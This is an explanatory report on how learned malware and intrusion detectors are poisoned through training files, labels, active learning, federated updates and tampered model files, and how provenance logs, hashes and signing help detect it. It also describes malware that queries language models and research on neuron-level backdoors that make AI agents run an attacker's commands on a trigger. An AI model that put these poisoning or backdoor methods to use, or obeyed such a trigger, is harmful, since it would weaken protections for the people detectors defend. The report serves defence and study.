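# Data poisoning of learned threat detectors and how monitoring for changes in behaviour can reveal it

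## How learned threat detectors work and why they are retrained

A learned detector is a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that scores files or network traffic as malicious or benign. Security companies use learned detectors alongside signatures, which are fixed patterns, such as a file hash or a byte sequence, that identify known malware. A signature stops working once the malware no longer matches it. Learned detectors cope better with change, but they too go out of date, so companies keep retraining them on new examples. Each retraining gives an attacker a chance to poison the data, which means tampering with the training examples or their labels so that the detector makes errors the attacker wants. A poisoned detector can miss chosen malware while its overall accuracy looks normal. Comparing the detector's behaviour across versions and over time is one way to find such a fault.

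### From a file to a verdict

Dynamic analysis runs a suspect program in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and records its behaviour. Static analysis reads the file without running it. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues point out in *BODMAS* that dynamic analysis takes more computing time and that some malware checks for a sandbox and stays inactive if it finds one. Static analysis is faster, but it can be less effective on packed files, whose real code stays compressed or encrypted until the program runs. Many commercial products rely on static detectors because these can block a file before it runs.

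*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) lists the measurements that its static detector takes from one Windows program. The file is 33,334 bytes long and first appeared in January 2017, although the timestamp in its header reads April 2013. It imports 41 functions from Windows libraries, including GetTickCount, which returns the time since the computer started. Its code section is 3,584 bytes long and has an entropy of 6.37, on a scale from 0 to 8 that measures how evenly the byte values are spread. Compressed or encrypted data comes close to 8. The file contains 3,818 zero bytes and 170 runs of readable text, none of which looks like a web address or a file path. It has no code-signing certificate. Anderson and Roth did not label the file as either malware or benign software.

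These measurements are the file's features. A classifier needs a list of numbers that is the same length for every file, but one program may import 41 functions and another several thousand. The EMBER code handles this with the "hashing trick", in which a hash function assigns each combination of library name and function name to one of 1,024 slots, and the list records which slots the file's imports fall into. If two functions land in the same slot, the model cannot distinguish them. The code also converts byte counts to proportions, so the 3,818 zero bytes become about 0.115. The full list has 2,351 numbers.

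Anderson and Roth trained a model of 100 decision trees on 600,000 such lists, half from malicious files and half from benign ones. Each tree is a branching set of yes-or-no tests on single features, such as whether the entropy of a section exceeds some value. The tests lead to one of 31 leaves, each of which holds a number. The training procedure adds the trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. To score a file, the model adds the numbers from the 100 leaves that the file reaches and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The training procedure, not an analyst, chooses the tests based on the training examples, so someone who can change the examples can change the tests.

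In the last step, the detector compares the score with a threshold and flags the item if the score is higher. With a threshold of 0.871, one of the settings that Anderson and Roth report, the detector would flag the program with 41 imports if it scored 0.90 and let it run if it scored 0.80.

Some detectors don't use hand-picked features. MalConv, a neural network, reads the raw bytes of the file. Anderson and Roth trained it for ten days on two graphics processors, and it caught 92.2% of the malware in their test. Their decision trees caught 93% after three hours of training on a laptop, with a similarly low false alarm rate.

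Network intrusion detectors follow the same steps, but their input is commonly a summary of one connection: its duration, its ports and protocol, and the packets and bytes sent each way. Ordinary traffic differs considerably between organisations, so a model trained on one network may do badly on another. Some network detectors learn only what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. Labels are also harder to get, because one can't submit a connection to dozens of antivirus products as one can a file.

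### Recall, false positives and the choice of threshold

Recall is the share of malicious items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags. Anderson and Roth tested their trees on 100,000 malicious and 100,000 benign files, and the percentages they report correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Threshold of 0.871 | A lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
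| Malicious files flagged | 92,990 | 98,200 |
| Malicious files missed | 7,010 | 1,800 |
| Benign files flagged | under 100 | under 1,000 |
| Benign files passed | over 99,900 | over 99,000 |

At a threshold of 0.871, the detector catches 92,990 of 100,000 pieces of malware (93%), with a false positive rate below 0.1%. At the lower threshold, it catches 98.2%, with a false positive rate just below 1%. If a company moves from the lower threshold to 0.871, its customers get about 900 fewer false alarms on these files, but the detector misses about 5,200 more pieces of malware.

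The higher threshold can be the better choice, even though it misses more malware, because malware is rare on most computers. If the machines in a large firm opened a million benign files and 100 malicious ones in a month, the lower threshold would catch 98 of the malicious files and could raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. The higher one would catch 93 and raise fewer than 1,000 false alarms. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) note in *EMBER2024* that many detection tasks require a false positive rate below 0.1%.

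A recall figure also depends heavily on the malware in the test. Anderson and Roth counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors flagged it, and they describe the resulting dataset as relatively "easy". In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran a later EMBER classifier on two other malware collections, and it caught 73.4% of one and 42.1% of the other.

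### The retraining cycle

The cycle begins with collecting samples. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) report that many samples come from threat-intelligence platforms where anyone, including an attacker, can submit files. Companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, partly because benign software is so varied, with custom programs and many versions of each popular product. Screening that many files thoroughly takes specialist staff and tools. Companies can add files they have vetted themselves, but those sets are small.

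Few of the labels used in training come from human analysts. VirusTotal, a service widely used for labelling, runs each submitted file through about 70 antivirus products, and the label is based on their votes. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five products with no known business ties to one another flagged it. They labelled it benign if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and they discarded the rest. They collected 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but that later received enough votes to count as malicious. A company that applied the same rule on the day these files arrived would have trained its model to treat them all as benign. Waiting reduces such errors, but it means training on older malware. It also does little to stop an attacker who can influence the votes.

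The obvious way to retrain a detector is to start again with all the old and new data together, but *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as impractical once a collection grows towards billions of files. Training on the new files alone takes less computation, but it tends to erase what the model had learned about older malware, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is a compromise that trains the model on new data while preserving the old knowledge, for example by replaying a stored sample of past files or penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for those files.

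Before release, the company tests the candidate model on files that it kept out of training. A realistic test uses files newer than the training data, because the model will have to classify new files once it is in use. Joyce and colleagues trained on 52 weeks of files and tested on the following 12. The company also sets the threshold before release, usually by fixing a tolerable false positive rate and accepting whatever recall results. Then it ships the model to customers and starts collecting samples again. Some companies have automated much of this, so that new samples automatically trigger feature extraction and retraining. *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019), from the security company FireEye, describes the initial training as only the start of the process.

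### Concept drift

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, detected an average of 500,000 new malicious files a day in 2025, according to Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025). The average rose 4.4% to 522,000 in 2026, according to CNews' *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов* (2026). The AV-TEST Institute, which tests security products, sees about 450,000 new samples a day, according to a figure that Ghiani and colleagues cite. These totals overstate how much malware is new, because many files belong to the same families, which are groups of malicious programs that share code or an author. Twelve families account for 34% of the malicious files that Joyce and colleagues gathered for training and testing.

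Concept drift is change over time in the data, or in the relation between data and labels, that makes a trained model outdated. Sophos AI's *Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) says a freshly trained model should classify the next week's files very well but struggle with new files six months later. Elastic's *Beware Steep Decline* gives the same warning about security models in general.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect month by month. They trained decision trees on EMBER files from 2017 and 2018, set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and tested the model on files from October 2019 to September 2020. The F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious), fell from 98.6% on held-back files from the training period to 92.1% in the last month. The model hardly ever flagged a benign file in that month, so almost all of the loss was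 missed malware. Recall, calculated from the F1 scores, fell from about 97% to about 85%.

F1 fluctuated between those points. It was 94.9% in October 2019, rose to 97.8% the following June and then dropped by more than five percentage points in three months. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to its performance in any given month. Benign software also changes over time. A model trained on SOREL-20M, a collection of nearly 20 million files, maintained its F1 better over the year, but its false positive rate jumped to 4.8% in February 2020, almost fifty times the target.

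Much of the decline in detectors' accuracy seems to come from unfamiliar malware families. Joyce and colleagues found little sign of drift overall across their 12 test weeks, and their model had a recall of 94.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. It did worse on 2,709 test files from 75 families that were absent from the training data. On a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, the model scored 0.90 for those families, against 0.997 for a model trained and tested on the whole collection. Part of that gap arises because high precision is easier to achieve on the full test, which had equal numbers of benign and malicious files, than on the test of new families, which had 112 benign files for every malicious one. Joyce and colleagues still conclude that the model detects new versions of known families well and new families less well.

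### The datasets behind the experiments

Companies rarely publish their training data, so research on poisoned detectors relies on a few public collections. The first release of EMBER covers 1.1 million Windows files, 300,000 of them unlabelled. It contains features and file hashes but not the files themselves, because copyright prevents researchers from sharing many benign programs. EMBER2024 extends it to 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android applications and PDF documents. BODMAS is smaller, with 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows files, but its malware has dates and family names curated by a security company's analysts. The malware spans 581 families, so a researcher can check whether a model has stopped detecting one of them.

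Researchers usually draw their Android datasets from AndroZoo, a large repository of applications. Ghiani and colleagues use two such datasets, ELSA and TESSERACT. An application counts as malicious in ELSA if ten VirusTotal scanners flag it, and in TESSERACT if four do.

Most of these collections are far smaller than a commercial training set. A thousand poisoned files would make up 0.17% of EMBER's labelled training data but only 0.001% of a company's training set of a hundred million files, so laboratory results need to be adjusted for scale before they are applied to a commercial product.

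### Evasion, poisoning and tampering

An attacker who wants malware to get past a learned detector can change the malware or the model. In evasion, the attacker alters a malicious file so that an unchanged model scores it as benign. Košťál and Jureček produced 44,347 altered files, and 98.35% of them got past their EMBER classifier, though the classifier had missed more than half of the source collection before any alteration.

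Data poisoning takes place earlier than evasion, during the collection or labelling of the training files. The company's training procedure then builds the error into the model. Poisoning takes more initial effort than evasion, but Severi and colleagues observe that a single successful attack can let many different malicious files through.

Model tampering means changing a model's parameters or file directly, rather than through its training data. The attacker needs access to where the company builds, stores or delivers the model. Severi and colleagues think an outsider is unlikely to gain control of the training procedure, because security companies tend to train in-house or at least keep control of the software. They regard the open supply of training files as the weaker point.

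Both poisoning and tampering can lower the model's accuracy on all kinds of files. A company has a good chance of noticing this in its ordinary tests, and it can then keep the old version. Targeted under-detection is harder to notice because the model misses only one file, one family or any file that carries a particular pattern, and performs as before on everything else. Severi and colleagues use "targeted" more narrowly, for attacks on a single file, and call attacks that depend on a pattern "backdoors".

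Joyce and colleagues' test set holds 303,000 malicious files, of which 2,709 belong to the 75 new families. A model that went from catching all 2,709 to catching none would lose 0.9 of a percentage point of recall. Without any poisoning, the F1 score of the EMBER model that Yang and colleagues followed dropped by more than three points between July and August 2020.

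## Why signatures miss malware that changes its form

Signatures catch malware that a company has already catalogued, but they often fail once a file's bytes change, and some malware changes its bytes with every copy. Signatures may therefore miss the same malware as a poisoned learned detector, which makes the poisoning more harmful.

### Hashes, byte patterns and rules

The simplest signature is a hash, a short code computed from the whole file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. A scanner computes the hash of each new file and looks it up in a list of hashes from known malware. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so false alarms are very rare. But changing a single byte gives a completely different hash, so this method detects only exact copies of malware already on the list.

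Similarity hashes tolerate small changes to a file because they give similar codes to similar files. Joyce and colleagues used one called TLSH to keep near-duplicates out of EMBER2024. An earlier evaluation had found that TLSH wrongly matched files only 0.00181% of the time at the cut-off they chose. To match a new file, the company still needs an earlier file that is nearly the same.

A byte-pattern signature is a sequence of bytes from a known malicious file. The rest of the file can change without affecting the match, so one pattern can catch many versions of a program. To write one, a security company needs at least one earlier sample that contains the sequence, and a large stock of benign files to check that the sequence doesn't occur in ordinary software.

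A rule combines several conditions. For example, it might flag any file under one megabyte that imports a certain function and contains at least two of three phrases. An analyst usually writes such a rule after comparing several members of a malware family, and it can match a new member that lacks one of the phrases. Loosening the conditions catches more malware but also flags more benign files. Very loose rules, which describe generally suspicious traits rather than a particular family, are called heuristics.

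All of these signatures can miss a program that does the same thing as a known one but is written differently. Suppose two harmless programs each add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and print the answer, 5,050. The first uses a loop to keep a running total, and the second multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. The hash of the first program does not match the second. Because the second program has no loop, it also does not match a byte pattern from the first program's loop or a rule that requires a loop and a running total. An analyst who had both programs could write a signature for each, but there are endless ways to write a program that prints 5,050. Computer scientists have also proved that no general method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing.

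### Packed, polymorphic and metamorphic malware

A packed program contains a small routine that restores its compressed or encrypted code when the program starts. A scanner that reads the file on disk finds the routine but not the code that a signature would match. A signature for the routine itself would cause false alarms, because makers of legitimate software also pack their programs, to save space or to deter copying. Joyce and colleagues identified the packing tool for 99,235 files, about 6% of the malicious files in EMBER2024. They relied on antivirus verdicts, which often leave it out, so the true share of packed files is probably higher.

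Polymorphic malware encodes the same code differently in each copy, so the copies have different hashes and may share no useful byte pattern. Once a copy runs, though, the original code appears in the computer's memory, and a product that scans memory can match it with an old signature. According to Ghiani and colleagues, a fairly small number of families dominate Android malware for years at a time and keep producing polymorphic variants.

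Metamorphic malware changes its code from one copy to the next while keeping its function. Scanning memory helps much less against it, because the running code differs too. Its actions, such as the files it opens and the servers it contacts, can stay the same, so products that monitor behaviour can still catch it. However, they have to let the program run, at least in a sandbox.

### Malware that antivirus products missed

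The challenge set of EMBER2024 contains 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first. Joyce and colleagues collected them over 64 weeks, and roughly half are 32-bit Windows programs. The products use signatures, heuristics and learned models, so the files evaded all three methods. Joyce and colleagues describe such complete misses as rare and say they last until companies add new signatures.

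Many more files must get past any one antivirus product, since most customers have only one and not 70. The set also leaves out malware that fewer than five products had recognised by the time of the later scan. The set is therefore a collection of hard cases, and one can't use it to estimate how often signatures fail.

The files were also hard for a new learned detector to identify. Joyce and colleagues mixed them with the 303,000 benign files from their test set and ran their own decision-tree model on the mixture. It scored 0.57 on the measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, far below its score for new families. The mixture had 48 benign files for every malicious one, an easier balance than in the test of new families, so the lower score must come from the malware itself.

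A company that chooses a detector by its score on an ordinary test may pick the one that is far worse at detecting evasive malware. Joyce and colleagues trained one model only on Android applications and another on all formats. On the ordinary Android test, the Android model scored 0.99 and the general model 0.97. On the 256 evasive Android files in the challenge set, mixed with benign ones, the Android model scored 0.24 and the general model 0.76.

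### Files altered in the laboratory

Košťál and Jureček tested their altered files on VirusTotal as well as on the EMBER classifier. Most of the ten leading products they singled out still detected the files well, but some of the other products missed many of them.

Košťál and Jureček review earlier experiments in which the size of this effect varied widely. In one, 65 products scanned each file, and the median number that flagged it fell from 54 to 26 when a trained model chose the changes and to 16 when the changes were random. The products were apparently reacting to changes of form in general, since random changes reduced detection more than chosen ones. In another experiment, on 200 files, the average number of detections fell from 46.6 to 34.5. In a third, a tool's files evaded commercial products only 2.3% of the time on average, although more than half of them had evaded the EMBER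 classifier.

These results probably overstate the danger to customers. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether their altered files still worked, and a program that no longer runs is harmless even if no product flags it. They also point out that products on VirusTotal may run with different settings from the commercial versions, for example without cloud analysis.

Nobody had used the altered files in an attack. The challenge set is closer to real use because its files came from outside submissions, but attackers may not have used all of them, since researchers and security testers also upload files to VirusTotal.

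### Malware that uses language models

McBroom (2026) reports in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* that such uploads account for most of the known malware that involves AI. McBroom, of Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed 405 samples. Some imitated an AI brand, some contained code written by a language model, and some queried a model while running. Only 12 were found on computers protected by the company's endpoint software. The rest, about 97%, were found only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal.

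McBroom reports that the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer, and concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs. The company sells such protection, and its figures cover only its own customers. They also leave out malware that was written with a language model but shows no recognisable signs of it.

Language models could in principle make metamorphic malware easier to write, because they can produce many different programs that do the same job. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the closest known attempt, PROMPTFLUX, which was built to request new code from Google's Gemini model to help it avoid antivirus software. One version requested a complete rewrite of the program every hour. In the samples that Google examined, however, its developer had disabled the function that would replace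 the old code. Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network, and it shut down the accounts and other assets behind it.

The malware that attackers have actually used employs language models for other purposes:

| Program | What the language model does | Status in Google's reports |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the program's own code | Experimental |
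| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that search for, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system details | Used in attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | Helps search an infected computer for passwords and similar secrets | Used in attacks |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote decoy code for the program before its release | Used in attacks |

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model during a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine in 2025. According to the detailed account in Google's 2025 report, PROMPTSTEAL obtains commands from the model and runs them, but it does not use the model to rewrite its own file. A signature for a known copy of that file would therefore still work. The report's summary describes PROMPTSTEAL more broadly, listing it with PROMPTFLUX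 as an example of malware that generates scripts and disguises its own code.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) links the malware CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM to attacks on Ukrainian organisations by hackers with suspected ties to Russia. Both programs contain large amounts of code that does nothing useful but makes them look harmless. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. CANFAIL contains comments, apparently written by a language model, that describe parts of the code as unused. Malware authors have long padded their programs by hand or with simpler tools, so using a language model mainly saves them work.

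Later reports mostly describe malware and tools that act with less human direction. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries four language models before choosing its next action and can continue if one is unavailable. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly using autonomous systems made up of several AI agents. A program that chooses its actions as it runs is harder to recognise by a fixed sequence of actions, but its file may stay the same.

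An attacker who can have a new script written for each victim has little need for malware that rewrites itself. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports a case from June 3, 2026 that the security company Huntress investigated. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials and ran an AI-written script that listed the users, computers and groups on the victim's network. Because the script was a one-off, no security company could have had its hash beforehand. The rest of the intrusion followed a familiar pattern, from the remote login to the theft of data with ordinary cloud tools, so a product that monitored behaviour had several chances to notice it.

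### Why products combine signatures with learned detectors

Signatures remain a basic part of antivirus products because they are fast, raise few false alarms and have a long record of use, according to Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. Looking up a hash takes very little computing time, even in a long list. A list of hashes raises far fewer false alarms than a learned detector, and practically none unless someone has added a benign file to it. An antivirus company can delete a wrong entry without affecting the others, whereas correcting a learned detector usually means retraining it, which can change its verdicts on many other files.

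Signatures are also stable. A known file gets the same verdict after every update as long as its entry stays on the list. A natural or malicious shift in the training data can change what a learned detector flags, but it does not remove a hash from a list. An attacker would have to tamper with the list itself to do that. Byte patterns are somewhat more vulnerable because companies generate some of them automatically from collected malware, so someone who influences the collection might influence the patterns.

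Ghiani and colleagues explain that products add learned detectors to recognise slightly modified versions of known malware. Changing one byte of a file stops it from matching a known hash, but barely affects most of the numbers that an EMBER-type detector uses to compute its score.

Using signatures alongside a learned detector can also hide the errors of a poisoned model. Suppose a product receives 1,000 malicious files, of which 800 match a signature, and the learned detector flags 150 of the other 200, so the product catches 950. If a poisoned update then makes the learned detector miss 300 of the 800 files that match, the signatures still catch them and the total remains 950. The damage appears only when attackers send altered versions of those 300 files, which no longer match. To find the fault earlier, the company has to test the learned detector with the signatures switched off.

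Learned detectors also lose accuracy as malware changes, a problem called concept drift, so they need regular retraining. Like a signature, a static detector relies on a file's form, though less rigidly. It could fail to connect the two programs that print 5,050 if their features differed enough. Košťál and Jureček found that the older EMBER classifier, trained on files collected up to 2018, caught only 42.1% of a malware collection, while the newer EMBER2024 model caught 97.6% of it. The older model's age is probably not the only cause of the gap, because the newer model also had more training files and features, and its training data may have included some of the same malware.

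A learned detector retrained on recent files still depends indirectly on signatures, because many of the antivirus products that supply its labels rely heavily on them.

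## How a tampered update reaches a detector

A detector update contains a new model, and sometimes a new threshold, that a company produces from labelled training files. An attacker can interfere with the files, the labels, the choice of files for retraining, the contributions of outside participants or the finished model. Each route requires the attacker to control something different and leaves traces in different records.

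### Files submitted to shared feeds

Many training files come from platforms where anyone can submit samples. To use this route, an attacker needs an account and files that the company is likely to collect. The attacker usually can't choose the labels, but clean-label poisoning doesn't require this because every inserted example carries its correct label.

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) simulates a company that adds files from an outside feed to its training set. The feed included malware altered to look benign. When the company labelled this malware as benign and it made up 2.85% of the training data, the detector's recall fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. When the company labelled it correctly, performance stayed stable, so access to the feed did little harm in this experiment unless the labels were also wrong.

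The model itself was damaged less than the drop in recall suggests. The threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.79 after retraining, and the false positive rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. A measure of how well the scores separate malicious from benign files across all thresholds stayed at 0.992. The company could probably have recovered much of the lost recall by lowering the threshold again, though this would have caused more false alarms. Other alterations, which made up 5.2% to 6.7% of the training data, lowered recall only to about 93%. Dolejš and colleagues tested a single retraining on a fairly small set of files, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an attacker keeps submitting files for months.

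The record to keep for this route is a log of each training file's origin, including the feed, submitting account and date. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one that built BODMAS) advise companies to keep such records and to separate public submissions from files they collected themselves. A log can reveal a burst of similar files from one account, but it is less useful if the attacker spreads the files over many accounts and several months.

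### Labels inherited from antivirus engines

An antivirus engine, the part of a product that scans files, may classify a file differently from a learned detector after a change of only a few bytes. Such a change can stop a signature from matching but barely affects most of the detector's features, so the engine may pass a malicious file that the detector still flags. A benign file that contains the bytes of a signature may also set off the engine, although its other features resemble those of benign software.

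If an attacker submits altered copies of a file and antivirus engines mislabel them, a company that takes its labels from those engines trains its detector on nearly identical files with opposite labels. With enough mislabelled copies, the detector can learn to misclassify the original too. The attacker has to control the engines' verdicts on the copies, but doesn't need to know anything about the detector.

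Yang and colleagues measured this effect with a method they call Bi-Iocane. They took labels from 13 antivirus engines and trained eight learned detectors, ranging from decision trees to neural networks that read raw bytes. Their collection held about 241,000 Windows files. They chose as targets 30 malicious and 30 benign files that the clean detectors had classified correctly, then added mislabelled near-copies of each to the training data.

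| Mislabelled files per target | Share of training data per target | Share for all 60 targets | Targets misclassified (average of eight detectors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 92.08% |

The main result was an average success rate of 92.08%, with poisoned samples making up 0.06% of the training data for each target and 3.7% for all 60 targets together. Yang and colleagues also tested the attack with a single target, a copy of the WannaCry ransomware. Four of the eight detectors missed it after training on five mislabelled copies, and all eight missed it after training on 100.

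Ordinary tests on clean files would barely have revealed the change. The average F1 score was 97.43% without poisoning and fell by at most 0.15 percentage points in any setting, though individual detectors lost up to about half a point.

The experiment is weaker evidence about real labelling services. Yang and colleagues uploaded 30 altered benign files to VirusTotal, and the average number of engines that flagged them rose from 0 to 25.9, enough for most companies to label them malicious. For 30 altered malicious files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, but a company that requires five or even twenty engines to flag a file would still label a typical one malicious. On the real service, the method therefore produced labels that could cause false alarms, but not the benign labels that would make a detector miss malware.

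Yang and colleagues also put the mislabelled files directly into the training set, whereas a company might never collect them or might discard them as near-duplicates. In a commercial training set of 100 million files, 0.06% would be 60,000 files for one target. The attacker might need fewer, because the effect may depend more on how many near-copies surround the target than on their share of the set.

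Android labels have a similar weakness, according to *Trust Under Siege*, a 2026 study by Lan, Demetrio and colleagues at EURECOM in France and other institutions. They uploaded 160 benign apps to VirusTotal, each containing a small piece of known malware that did nothing harmful there. Engines flagged all 160 apps, with an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagging each one. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps that they had repackaged without the malware, and no engine flagged any of them. The average of 13 votes is above the thresholds of ten and four used in the two Android datasets that Ghiani and colleagues studied.

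Lan and colleagues then simulated the effect on training, with TikTok as the target. Five mislabelled variants, or 0.015% of the training data, made a decision-tree detector flag the genuine app every time when its false positive rate was set at 1%. At a stricter rate of 0.1%, five variants had no effect on that detector, and 50 made it flag the app half the time. With five variants, two other detectors that used different features flagged TikTok in 80% and 90% of attempts, even at the stricter rate.

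The Android attack can make benign apps look malicious, but not the reverse. It directly causes false alarms, which could drive users away from a legitimate app. On a larger scale it can also lower recall. With 328 mislabelled apps, 1% of the training data, the recall of the decision trees fell from 85.2% to 83.9% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The recall of a neural network fell from 54.9% to 43.3%, although its results varied widely between runs. Unlike Bi-Iocane, the method also works only if the learned detectors ignore the part of the app that triggers the engines.

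A company can investigate suspicious labels more easily if it keeps each engine's dated verdict as well as the final label. Yang and colleagues recommend extra checks when engines disagree, when the vote is close to the threshold or when a label changes abruptly. For Android apps, the developer's digital signature is another useful record. Changing an app invalidates the original signature, so a supposed copy of TikTok without a valid signature from its developer is worth investigating.

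### Files chosen because they look unusual

Analysts can't examine every new file, so some companies use active learning, in which the current model helps choose the files that people label to train the next one. It typically selects files with scores close to the detection threshold or features unlike those in the training set. This makes good use of analysts' time, because the model learns little from another copy of a familiar file. But an attacker who can submit unusual-looking files can make them a larger share of the training data than of the incoming files.

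Suppose a company receives 100,000 files in a day, 100 of them from an attacker, and selects for training the 1,000 that its model is least certain about. If 80 of the attacker's files are among them, the attacker supplies 8% of the new training examples despite sending only 0.1% of the day's files.

The attacker still needs some influence over the labels, unless the poisoning works with correct ones. An analyst who examines the files carefully may label them correctly, and correct labels prevented the damage in the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues. The risk is greater when a company saves money by having antivirus engines label the selected files too. Lan and colleagues cite a 2024 Android malware experiment by McFadden and colleagues in which wrong labels introduced during active learning reduced the detector's general usefulness.

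To trace this kind of tampering, a company needs to know why it selected each file, what score the model gave the file at the time and who or what supplied the label. It can then compare the sources of the selected files with the sources of the whole feed. A source that supplies 0.1% of the feed but 8% of the selected files stands out, but it may be harmless, because a partner that specialises in new malware would produce the same pattern.

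### Updates from participants in federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place. In network intrusion detection, a central server sends the current model to participants, such as hospitals or factories. Each participant trains the model on its own traffic and sends back the resulting parameter changes. The server averages these changes, applies them to the shared model and starts another round. Participants don't have to reveal their traffic, so the server can't check it or its labels.

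The attacker needs to control at least one participant or the traffic it trains on. Staged traffic or wrong labels cause the normal training procedure to produce a misleading update. An attacker who controls the participant's software can send any numbers as its update.

Averaging offers little protection against a tampered update. Suppose 19 honest participants each send an increase of 0.10 in the weight that the shared model gives to some sign of an attack, and a twentieth, malicious participant sends a decrease of 1.90. The changes add up to zero, so the weight stays the same in that round. If the server limits every change to 0.10 in either direction, the malicious participant can only reduce the average increase from 0.10 to 0.09. It would then take ten malicious participants out of 20 to bring the average to zero.

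The limit works less well for rare attacks. If only three of the 20 participants have seen a certain kind of attack, the other honest ones may send no change to the relevant weight. Three malicious participants can then cancel the contributions of the three that have seen it, even with the limit in place. Accuracy on common attacks could stay the same. Some systems also count updates more heavily when they come from participants that report more data, so a malicious participant may gain influence by exaggerating how much it has.

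A log of each participant's contributions can show who repeatedly pushed the model in an unusual direction. However, an honest factory may look like an outlier among hospitals because its traffic is different. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the changes but not the individual ones. This protects participants' privacy, but it also prevents the server from keeping the log that would identify the attacker.

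### Downloaded base models and replaced model files

Some developers save time by downloading someone else's base model and adapting it to their own task. An attacker who publishes the base model, or takes over the publisher's account, can give it a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model err only when an input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, cites research in which backdoors survived adaptation and carried over to other tasks. This route matters mainly for detectors based on large neural networks, since a company can train decision trees from scratch in hours.

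An attacker with access to the company's build, storage or delivery systems can also replace or edit the finished model. The security company Trend Micro found 1,453 AI models in container registries, which store packaged software ready to run, and warned that many had exploitable vulnerabilities.

Microsoft published two accounts of tampered models in November 2026. In the first, its researchers showed that changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons was enough to make an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, according to the Help Net Security news report *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). The change required no retraining, and the agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. The attacker needed write access to the model's stored parameters, which a compromised account, development pipeline or storage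 system could provide. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

The second account, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can let an attacker run code on a victim's computer. It concerns coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. Both accounts support the view that an attacker can hide harmful behaviour in a model file, but neither estimates how much malware a tampered detector would miss.

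A threat detector may be easier to tamper with than an agent in one respect, because an attacker can make it miss more malware just by raising its threshold. If the product stores the threshold in a separate settings file, checking the model file would not reveal the change.

To detect a replaced file, the company can store a hash of the approved model and its settings where someone with access to the model can't change it. Comparing this hash with the installed copy's hash reveals any alteration. To see what changed, the company also needs the original parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious edits, but Microsoft's researchers say that reliable detection requires a comparison with the unmodified model. According to Pogorelec, ordinary fine-tuning changes parameters broadly, while implanting neurons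 tends to make large changes to a few groups of parameters.

Comparing successive versions this way is less useful when the company retrains the detector from scratch, because the new decision trees can differ from the old ones almost everywhere, even if the data and the training procedure are sound. The company can still check that the installed copy is identical to the version it approved.

A model file may also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when a program loads the file. Microsoft distinguishes this code from behaviour that the model has learned. A scanner may find the code, but learned behaviour is part of the model's parameters, so it contains no code to find.

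### What signing an update proves

Companies sign updates so that customers' software can reject altered ones. The company computes a hash of the update and uses a secret key to produce a digital signature from the hash. (Digital signatures are unrelated to the malware signatures that scanners use.) The customer's software checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the update has not changed since someone with access to the secret key signed it. Signing therefore protects against an attacker who replaces the file on a download server or on its way to the customer, unless the attacker has access to the key.

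Signing a model update gives no protection against tampering that happened before it was signed. If mislabelled files enter the training set in March and the company signs the resulting model in April, the signature on the poisoned model is valid.

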